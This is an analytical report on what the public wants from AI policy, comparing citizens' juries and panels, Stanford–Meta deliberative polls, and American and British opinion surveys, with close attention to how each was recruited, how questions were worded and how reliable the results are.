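The Irish jury met from September to December 2024 to consider whether Ireland should make more use of AI in healthcare. IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, commissioned and ran the jury. It recruited through an open call, publicised in RTÉ's *Public asked for their views on AI in healthcare*, rather than by writing to random addresses. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports 371 full applications for 24 places. The final draw matched jurors to the census on age, sex, education and other traits, but every applicant had noticed the call and cared enough to apply. An open call probably attracts even keener volunteers than a letter does.

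The jurors had five ways to vote on each proposal, from "Love it" down to "Loathe it". The top three, the lowest of which was "Live with it", all counted as support, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. This made agreement easier to reach, but a recommendation could in principle pass without any juror liking it, so an 80% vote might mean enthusiasm or resignation. *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (iheed, 2025) also mentions a minority report for jurors who disagreed.

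The jury passed 25 recommendations, including a national strategy by 2026 and a regulator with the power to license AI in healthcare and punish breaches. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury also wanted backup plans for when AI systems fail and a separate commissioner to handle complaints. The jurors sent an open letter to two ministers in February 2025, and Saintraint reported that the government's response was still pending that month. A senior health service official welcomed the emphasis on people, but had also sat on the jury's oversight panel.

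Belgium's government convened its panel during the country's rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people by lot. They met for three weekends between February and April 2024. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the panel's facilitators, Missions Publiques, describes the result as a citizens' vision of what is and isn't desirable. Unlike the other groups, the panel did not write a list of recommendations.

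The vision has nine key messages, on subjects from work and schools to deepfakes and the environment. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024, also contains more specific ideas, such as a minimum age for some AI applications and payment for artists whose work AI imitates. The members discussed money more openly than the Swiss did. They cited an estimate that Europe would need several hundred billion euros to keep up in AI, but left governments to answer where the money would come from and how best to spend it.

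The panel first met after negotiators had settled the content of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so it was too late to influence the largest decision on its subject. In a press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the Act. Panel members asked for follow-up and presented their work to policymakers and companies in May 2024. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that AI should "leave no one behind", according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the beEU final event*. She was repeating one of the panel's own phrases, which did not commit the Commission to any action.

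### What the four groups had in common

| | Switzerland | Snohomish County | Ireland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A label for human work | Tell residents when they are dealing with AI | Public reports on compliance | A label for AI-generated works |
| Human oversight | Limit AI's power to decide alone | Humans make all final decisions | AI works alongside humans | A "human in the loop" and human contact |
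| Education | Courses for all ages | Training for county staff | Training for health workers, public campaigns | AI in schools, information for everyone |
| Jobs | A levy on providers that cause lasting losses | A limit on replacing staff, which failed | AI never replaces humans | AI helps people without replacing them |

The entry on staff training in Snohomish is less certain than the others because it comes from *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article that the German democracy group Mehr Demokratie wrote with help from AI.

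The groups came from four countries and had different questions and experts, so their agreement is unlikely to be an accident of who attended. It also fits the Swiss survey, in which 90% said AI systems should always make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. Three of the groups wanted new public bodies to oversee AI, much as the British public had wanted independent regulators for GM food.

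But high voting thresholds also favour recommendations of this kind. Telling residents that they are talking to a machine takes little effort and requires no member to give anything up, so a recommendation to do it can easily reach 80%. A cap on errors or a promise to protect jobs is harder to pass because it forces some members to give up something they want. The agreement between the groups is probably real, but it may leave out the questions that most divided their members.

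### Recommendations that pull against each other

Some of the conflicts remained in the final documents. Under the same heading, the Swiss participants wanted to make AI accessible to everyone and to avoid an "all-AI" world. They also asked that everyone remain free not to use AI. A canton could meet these goals by keeping its counters and phone lines open alongside an AI service, but it would pay for two systems and save less from the new one.

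In Belgium, the members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. If the tax falls on machines that take over people's work, it raises less money when employers follow the panel's wishes and keep their workers, so retraining would then need another source of funds. The Swiss levy on providers that cause job losses has the same problem.

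The Irish jurors asked for health information systems that can exchange data, and for strong data security. Connecting hospital records would give an AI system more of a patient's history, but each new connection is another place where data could leak. According to The Independent, the jurors also wanted more funding and training to support the introduction of AI. Requiring a regulator to license systems first would slow that introduction. The jurors may well have thought the delay worthwhile, but a minister would still need to know how long a delay they would accept for a product that could help patients.

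Snohomish County's members recommended that humans always make the final decision. They also recommended that when an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee check the outcome by hand and offer a way to appeal. The council could read this check as an extra safeguard after a human decision, or as permission for the software to decide most cases itself, with staff reviewing only the bad outcomes. Suppose the county receives 1,000 applications for a benefit and the software recommends refusing 200. Staff would have to decide all 1,000 under the first rule but would check only the 200 refusals under the looser reading, so nobody would notice a payment made by mistake.

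## Does deliberation change what people think about AI?

The Swiss survey and the Swiss assembly produced different priorities, and it was unclear whether the members had changed their minds or the assembly had let them raise more concerns. A deliberative poll avoids this problem by asking people the same questions before and after they discuss a subject. Most deliberative polls on AI come from the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which ran several of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook. They suggest that deliberation does change opinions about AI, usually by a point or less on a scale from 0 to 10. The clearest shifts have been towards rules and user control. There is less evidence of change on questions where people have to give up some of one goal to get more of another.

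### How a deliberative poll measures a change of mind

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method's aim as showing what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it in depth. Organisers first survey a sample of the population. They give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they take the survey again.

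In 2019, 523 people travelled to Dallas for "America in One Room" to discuss five subjects, including immigration and health care (Bzdek, 2026, *Can deliberation save democracy?*). The Meta forums took place by video and were moderated by software. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes rooms of typically 5 to 12 people, where each speaker has up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue takes over. The group can vote to move on to the next proposal. The software also prompts quiet members to speak and steps in if someone is abusive.

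Each participant in a deliberative poll answers the final survey alone. Participants don't write a joint report, and proposals don't need the 80% support required in Snohomish County and Ireland. The poll can therefore record a lasting disagreement that an assembly might have played down to finish its report.

The control group takes both surveys but does nothing in between. Suppose a county asks whether its benefits chatbot may read claimants' files. Support among the deliberators rises from 40% to 55%, and support in the control group rises from 42% to 47%. The effect of deliberation is the first change minus the second:

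(55 − 40) − (47 − 42) = 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

A news story about wrong answers from chatbots might have changed views in both groups, and some people think a question over once a pollster has asked it. Subtracting the control group's change from the deliberators' change removes both influences, provided that the deliberators would otherwise have changed as much as the controls did. Goyal and colleagues reanalysed Meta's 2023 forum and found that disagreement within the control group had grown on only one of 44 questions. People who only took the survey twice had moved closer together, which an organiser without a control group could easily have mistaken for a benefit of discussion.

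### Who turns up

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full recruitment figures for that forum, which covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov assigned 3,974 of them to the forum and 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited to the forum, 1,545 (39%) deliberated, while 74% of the control group completed their second survey.

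Both groups had expressed interest, so the comparison is fairer than one between volunteers and everyone else. But the control group includes many people who would not have attended a weekend of discussion. If those who attended were more open to changing their minds, some of the difference between the groups would be due to that openness rather than to deliberation. YouGov weighted the results by age, sex and education, and the lab considers them generalisable to each country's population. That is a strong claim for an opt-in sample, given the errors Pew found in such samples.

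The same difficulty arose in India, where only 271 of the 570 people in the deliberating and control groups completed the final survey (Serban, *Deliberating AI in India*).

### Meta's forums of 2023 and 2024

In 2022, Meta's first forum with Stanford brought together 6,342 people from 32 countries to discuss harm and safety in virtual worlds. The 2023 forum considered 38 proposals about chatbots, on matters such as whether they should use a person's past conversations, discuss offensive topics or behave like humans.

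Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Participants also became more aware of AI's faults. Across the four countries, the survey statement about AI that gained the most support was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement with it rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, the statement that gained the most support was about the privacy risk when users type in personal information. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than those who had, but the gap usually narrowed.

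The 2024 forum moved on to AI agents, which take actions for a user as well as answering questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Another 1,033 people were in the control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

Personalisation can conflict with privacy, because an agent that remembers earlier conversations can be more useful but has to keep a record of them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported this memory, especially with transparency and user controls. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standard ones. Participants were evidently willing to let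 agents keep some personal data in return for a better service. But if each user can switch the memory off, the group does not have to settle the conflict, because people who value privacy and people who value convenience can choose different settings. That control would not protect the privacy of a friend or relative whom a user has described to the agent.

### Six companies and their agents

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held what it called the first industry-wide forum, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the organisations that vetted the briefing, including two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project.

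In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The report lists this approval and privacy safeguards as conditions for greater autonomy. Participants also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

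The result on approval involves a real conflict, since an agent that stops to ask is slower and takes more of its user's attention. Telling people when they are dealing with an agent burdens users very little, and the Swiss survey had found 90% support for something similar without any deliberation. People may not need to deliberate to prefer approval either. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey linked to the forum in which about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask first, even if this makes them slower. Neither Meta's summary nor Stanford's gives percentages from before and after the discussion, so it is hard to tell how much the discussion added to a view that most people may already have held.

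Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced that more companies would join a second forum later in 2026. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, an invitation to a symposium in July 2026, listed past deliberations, the most recent from 2025.

### AI glasses, with figures

The lab also ran forums with Meta on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The American forum took place in November 2025 with 319 participants. The lab's *AI Wearables* mentions a sister forum of 250 people in India. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the lab published the American results question by question (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

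| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | −0.76 |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | +0.04 |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | +0.64 |
| Workplaces and schools set the rules on their premises | 62.7% | 80.4% | +1.30 |
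| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +0.20 |
| There are no rules on using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −1.04 |

The changes of 0.04 and 0.20 are small enough to be due to chance. None of the figures is adjusted for change in the control group. The report shows that the two groups gave similar answers at the start, except on two proposals, but doesn't give the control group's later answers.

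The support columns can mislead, because many people had no opinion at first. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59.2% to 67.9%, but the share with no opinion fell from 10.7% to 1.7% and the average rating hardly moved. Most of the new supporters could be people who previously had no opinion. Similarly, support for glasses that automatically decide what to record fell by only 2 points, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

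The three proposals on recording come close to a ranking of convenience against control. After deliberation, recording only on command averaged 8.6, asking first 5.6 and full autonomy 2.4. However, participants rated each proposal separately and could support more than one. Since 85.5% supported the strictest proposal and 46.0% supported the middle one, at least 31% must have supported both. The middle proposal is the compromise between the two goals, and discussion did not change its average rating. On the same question about a future in which many people wear AI glasses, support for asking first fell from 46.9% to 40.5%, although that change could be due to chance.

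In the discussions, participants found cases where strict control has drawbacks. Glasses that constantly interpret their surroundings could read text aloud to a blind wearer without requesting permission each time, and could start recording on their own in an emergency. None of the three proposals included an exception for such cases, so the ratings don't show how many people would accept constant processing for disabled users but reject it for everyone else.

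The forum also asked participants about sharing data in return for a benefit. After deliberation, urban participants rated their willingness to share their preferences for personalised recommendations, such as holiday plans, at 5.8 on average. They rated their willingness to share financial data for help managing money or filing a tax return at 4.5. Suburban and rural participants were also less willing to share financial data, although help with a tax return is arguably more useful than holiday plans.

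### Deliberating on Colorado's AI law

A month before the forum on glasses, the lab asked people about a law. In 2024, Colorado had passed the first state law of its kind to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, people who had a decision go against them would have had the right to get a statement of reasons, correct the data and, if feasible, appeal to a human. The governor signed the law with reservations about its effect on innovation (Rice, 2026, *SB 189*).

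Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 event, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop AI and organisations that use it. The conflict was between protecting people from unfair decisions and sparing businesses the expense of proving that their systems are fair.

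The lab's page on the event gives no before-and-after figures for the proposals, so it doesn't show where opinion changed most or least. The sample sizes also limit what such figures could prove. If the groups were random samples, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 points between the national deliberators and their controls in the final survey. For the 52 people from Colorado, whose law was under discussion, the gap could be about 18 points, so only a very large change would stand out clearly.

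In May 2026, the state's legislature weakened the law and delayed it until January 2027. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that organisations will have to tell consumers when they use AI for an important decision and offer an appeal, but will no longer have to disclose how the system helped make the decision. Most groups in these consultations have asked for safeguards such as notice and appeal.

Another deliberative poll, also with a control group, covered public bodies' use of AI to help place refugees, run welfare-to-work programmes and decide on parole. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, reports on its *Science and Technology* page that support for using AI rose as participants learned more. This is useful evidence for officials because one might have expected closer study to reduce support in areas such as parole and welfare.

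### Do the briefing and the moderator steer people?

A change of opinion is only valuable if people had good reasons for it, and the organisers control much of what participants hear. Fishkin stressed that participants in the 2023 forum had "grappled with the pros and cons of each proposal" and questioned competing experts. Outside vetting of the briefing makes crude propaganda unlikely, but it is less effective against a bias that the organisers and reviewers share. Comparing participants with a control group cannot reveal such a bias, because only the participants read the briefing.

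The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues offers an indirect test. In it, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six commercial chatbots about policy proposals. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, including 34 from Meta's 2023 forum. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had among the original deliberators. A control group that chatted with the same models about travel showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that the original deliberators' shifts came from a quirk of Stanford's briefings, although the chatbots and the briefings could still be biased in the same direction.

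The chatbots did not reproduce all the effects of the original polls. In those polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. Hearing from people on the other side may explain the difference, but the deliberators also spent far longer on the task than the chatbot users, whose conversations averaged ten minutes.

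Participants also influence each other. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 group discussions from 2021 about political reform, the economy and climate. They found that opinions shifted towards whichever view had dominated in the room, even among people who had said nothing about the proposal. The link was stronger where speakers supported their views with examples, while new arguments made no measurable difference. The study can't show that the discussions caused these shifts. Because the software assigns people to rooms at random, one persuasive speaker should have little effect on the overall result when there are hundreds of rooms, but a slanted briefing would reach every room.

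In the glasses forum, 20% of the Americans agreed that the software moderator sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, while more than 90% said it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. The lab doesn't say what the 20% had noticed. Some may have meant the prompts to consider opposing arguments, which are part of the design. It would still be worth finding out, because the method depends on neutrality and one in five is a large share.

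The forum's procedure does less to justify the choice of questions. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The topics covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether a company should release them. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) responds to the broader worry about corporate control by pointing to the alternative, a few employees making the rules behind closed doors. Siu also accepts that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants governments to create a framework for public deliberation. This is a reasonable case for holding the forums, but it doesn't show that the public would have picked the same questions.

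Taiwan's government was involved in a deliberation whose subject the lab lists as the use of AI to improve the integrity of information. According to a speech in the SayIt archive, more than 450 people took part in groups of ten, using Stanford's software. About 120 of them were practitioners, so the participants were not simply a sample of the public.

### How large are the changes, and do they last?

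Averages can hide changes of opinion, because people who move in opposite directions cancel each other out. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared pairs of people, checking whether the person who was keener on a proposal before the event was still keener afterwards. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, the order stayed the same for about 66% of pairs of deliberators and about 69% of pairs in the control group. Deliberation reshuffled opinions on 41 of the 44 questions, but the extra reshuffling was modest. Around three in ten pairs changed order when people simply took the survey twice, which suggests that many had no settled view on these questions to begin with.

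Deliberation did not always reduce disagreement, as people sometimes discover that they disagree about a proposal once they understand it better. In the 2022 forum, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among the deliberators and on only two among the controls.

Participants also learned more about some topics than others. In the glasses forum, the share who could define a hallucination, a false answer that an AI model presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use went from 12% to 13%. Participants didn't need to know this to give an informed opinion on whether glasses should ask before recording, but their opinions on what data companies should be free to train on would be less informed.

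Whether the changes last is largely unknown for AI. The forums of 2022 and 2023 held their second survey right after the final session, when the arguments were still fresh. Stanford describes the results of such deliberation as "durable steers" for companies, but only a later survey of the same people could confirm that they last. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues investigate whether people's judgements from deliberation carry over into their voting. That would be a demanding test of durability, but the results may not apply to AI, because voters choose between parties on many issues at once and AI products change much faster than parties do. A third survey would not be hard to arrange for the Meta forums, since the Stanford lab has already planned calls with participants from as far back as 2022 to tell them what the company did with their answers.

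Even if deliberation has a lasting effect on a few hundred people, their views might soon be out of date as a guide to what everyone else thinks. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of a new group of Americans in 2025. Deliberation raised the figure by 4.6 points in the first group and 9.0 in the second, both less than the 11.6-point drop between the two starting figures.

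## What do opinion polls say the public wants from AI, and how far can they be trusted?

Pollsters can repeat a question every few months, so polls track changing opinion better than deliberative events do. American polls from 2026 agree that most people think AI is developing too fast, most want more regulation, and few trust AI companies to decide how to develop and use it. The polls are a much weaker guide to which goals should come first, because support for one goal depends heavily on whether people can also support all the others.

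### Pace, control and jobs

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

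AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). Most also gave these ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

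Other polls found similar majorities who thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 63% in a February survey of 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), 60% of voters in a Fox News poll from the start of the year (Bevan, *To AI or Not To AI?*, 2026), and 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

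Polls are less clear about how fast people want AI to develop. A CBS News poll from September 2026 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least a third must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious, and a government choosing between slowing AI development and halting it would need to know which.

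### The Anthropic Public Record

The largest of these surveys is the Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to repeat it regularly. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Anthropic has also interviewed 81,000 Claude users, but the Public Record includes people who don't use AI.

| Subject | How people answered | Leading answers, and others of interest |
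|---|---|---|
| Hopes for AI | Chose three from a list of 17 | Curing diseases 48%, helping people with disabilities 36% |
| Fears about AI | Marked as many as they liked from a list of 20, then rated each | Job losses 64%, people losing the ability to think for themselves 56%, misinformation 52% |
| Areas where government should play more than a minimal role | Judged eight areas one by one | Privacy 56%, child safety 52%, liability for harm 49% |
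| Actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity | Chose three | Legal liability for AI companies 47%, safety before growth 44%, independent watchdogs 29%, slowing development 27% |
| Institutions they trust to decide about AI | Judged several institutions | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |

The result on trust is unflattering to Anthropic, so the company probably did not tilt that question in its own favour. The choice of options is a more realistic worry, because respondents could only pick from the hopes and remedies listed, just as participants in Meta's forums could only discuss the proposals they were given.

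### Britain and other countries

The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs an annual survey of people aged 16 and over. In the round that ended in March 2026, DSIT (2026) found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, while 47% reported easier access to information or advice, the most commonly reported benefit. The same wishes for accuracy and speed conflicted in the county's benefits chatbot.

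Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and that only 29% of Britons are excited. Across all the countries, people are about as likely to be excited as nervous, and are often both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that attitudes have changed little since 2023, after a sudden shift when ChatGPT appeared.

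### Ratings, lists and limited choices

Suppose the county polls its residents on the five wishes for its benefits chatbot. If it asks them to rate each wish separately, 90% could call each one important. If each resident has to choose two, the five percentages add up to 200% and average 40%, so one wish can gain support only if another loses it.

The same arithmetic applies to the Public Record. Respondents chose three hopes from a list of 17, so the average hope gets 300% ÷ 17, or about 18%, and the 48% for curing diseases is far above that. They could mark all 20 fears, however, and Anthropic counted everyone who chose 2 or higher on a five-point scale of worry, so the 64% for job losses includes people who were only somewhat worried. The company warns against comparing the two sets of numbers, which don't show that Americans fear for their jobs more than they hope for cures.

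Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used both formats in the same October poll. A majority was concerned about each issue on a list, but when people had to name their top two concerns, none reached half. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. The EPFL survey in Switzerland showed a similar drop when it limited people to two priorities. Navigator's safety option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. People with different worries can choose the same broad option, so a pollster can raise or lower an issue's rank by merging or splitting the options.

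AI can also look like a minor issue when people may choose only a few priorities. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of American voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Yet when Navigator asked people in October to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 21% included AI, while 61% included inflation and the cost of living. The two results are compatible, since a person can think AI regulation is urgent and food prices are more urgent. But a politician who had seen only the Fox News poll would expect AI to decide more votes than it probably will.

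Importance ratings still give some information about how the public ranks goals. In the AP-NORC poll, the gap of about 30 points between human control and innovation is too large to ignore. But many people must have rated both goals highly, and their answers don't show how much innovation they would give up for more control. Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between packages of features, can estimate this trade-off.

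### From 64% to 27%

Two of these polls seem to disagree about whether the public wants AI to slow down. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, but only 27% in the Public Record put slowing it down among their three preferred actions. Answers to other questions about pace also differed.

| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, on a Fox News poll | About 80% carefully |
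| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Labow, on AP-NORC's poll | 64% too fast |
| Do you support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe? | Future of Life Institute | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Which three actions would best ensure that AI benefits humanity? | Anthropic | 27% included slowing AI down |

The difference in dates explains little of the 37-point gap. AP-NORC interviewed people about ten months after the Public Record, and views on pace seem to have changed by only a few points in that time. In the Fox News poll from the start of 2026, 60% already said "too quickly", as did 63% in Pew's February poll.

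The sample isn't a likely explanation either. YouGov also ran the May poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast, a higher figure than AP-NORC's, so its panel seems, if anything, slightly more worried about pace. The Public Record did include 16- and 17-year-olds, but too few to matter much.

Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions. AP-NORC asked for a judgement about the pace of AI, and the Public Record asked for a remedy. Someone who thinks AI is developing faster than the law may want the law to catch up, and could reasonably choose liability and watchdogs instead of a slowdown. Respondents could also choose only three options, so slowing AI had to compete with "safety over growth". That option might slow companies down in practice, so some people may have seen no need to choose both. Nobody asked the same people both questions, so the effects of the wording and the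 limit can't be separated.

If the 27% who chose slowing AI are all among the 64% who think it is developing too fast, then about 42% of that larger group put a slowdown among their top three actions. The real share is probably a little lower, because a few people may want to slow AI for other reasons. So most people who think AI is developing too fast would put at least three other actions ahead of slowing it.

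The Fox News poll's finding that 80% favoured careful development deserves less weight, because few people would argue for carelessness and the only alternative offered was a race with China. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how researchers and governments use surveys about AI, warns against presenting benefits and risks as a choice between two extremes. A forced choice between goals is informative only if people might realistically want either option.

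### Do people have an opinion to report?

In the 1960s, the American political scientist Philip Converse studied people who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. Many had changed sides between interviews, in no consistent direction. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered because an interviewer asked. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

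Many people know little about AI. Across 25 countries in 2025, Pew Research Center found that a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about it, and 47% a little. Observers disagree about how settled public opinion on AI is. In a discussion in The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, one speaker described it as forming "in real time". Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, concluded that the British public had already made up its mind.

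The best evidence comes from asking the same people twice, as Converse did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers kept the same relative positions, and one near 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby.

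Even for a question of fact, how often people had used AI in the past month, the correlation was only 0.66. Opinions about AI's impact, at 0.64, were therefore almost as steady as people's reports of their own behaviour, though some people's behaviour may really have changed between the two surveys. The calculation for impact leaves out 152 of the 1,241 people, presumably because they answered "not sure" at least once. They are the people most likely to have no opinion, so the 0.64 probably overstates how settled opinion is among the public as a whole.

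A comparison of AP-NORC and Pew polls suggests that answers about AI's pace are the least reliable. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it, whereas AP-NORC's three answers about pace accounted for nearly all respondents.

| View of AI's pace | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not among the reported answers |

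The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both polls. The other two answers were much less common in Pew's poll, so some people who choose "about right" when they have to answer may have no view at all. Opinion could have changed in the seven months between the polls, but a real change would be unlikely to leave the most common answer almost unchanged.

### Agreement, wording and volunteer panels

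Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, a habit called acquiescence. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* lists it alongside satisficing, which means giving answers just good enough to finish the survey without thinking hard. Either habit could inflate a long series of importance ratings, because someone can click "very important" for every item.

Pollsters usually correct for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by also asking about the opposite statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked Americans to rate their agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the same sentence using "oppose", each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the score for "oppose", so a 6 became a 2, and someone who answered 6 to both sentences averaged 4, the neutral midpoint.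 This removes only part of the bias from the study's overall score for slowing AI, because that score includes a third item, about supporting public campaigns for a slowdown. Someone who answers 6 to all three items scores (6 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.7.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is less of a problem for the main results on pace and regulation. AP-NORC's question on pace and Annenberg's on whether government has done "too little" or "too much" don't ask people to agree with a statement. The Future of Life Institute's finding on a pause is more likely to be affected.

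An experiment can also test whether the wording pushes people towards one answer. In April 2023, YouGov asked three groups of respondents about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group that read no arguments, 61% in the group that read an argument in favour, and 60% in the group that read arguments on both sides. Short arguments therefore did little to shift opinion on this question, at least in 2023. The largest difference, three points, was far smaller than the effect of limiting people's choices.

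Recruitment adds a different kind of error. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points for the Public Record, but that figure leaves out the bias of a volunteer panel. In Pew's tests, the average error of opt-in samples was almost ten times that margin. The Public Record's size is useful for comparing states or studying small groups, but its national figures aren't necessarily more accurate than those from AP-NORC's 2,140 people. But an error of about 6 points couldn't turn the 15% who trust AI companies into a majority.

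### Users and non-users

People who frequently use AI are more positive about it. In Navigator's poll, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, the gap depended on the topic.

| View | Had not used AI in the past month | Used it many times or almost daily |
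|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 49% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |

AI users and non-users gave nearly the same answers on jobs and privacy. The 8-point gap between them on regulation could be due to chance, because the survey included only 253 non-users.

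The Public Record seems to contradict Annenberg's result on jobs, but the two surveys used different questions. Anthropic asked which harms concerned people personally, and 70% of people who didn't use AI were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Annenberg asked what would happen to employment in general. Heavy users may expect AI to destroy other people's jobs but not their own.

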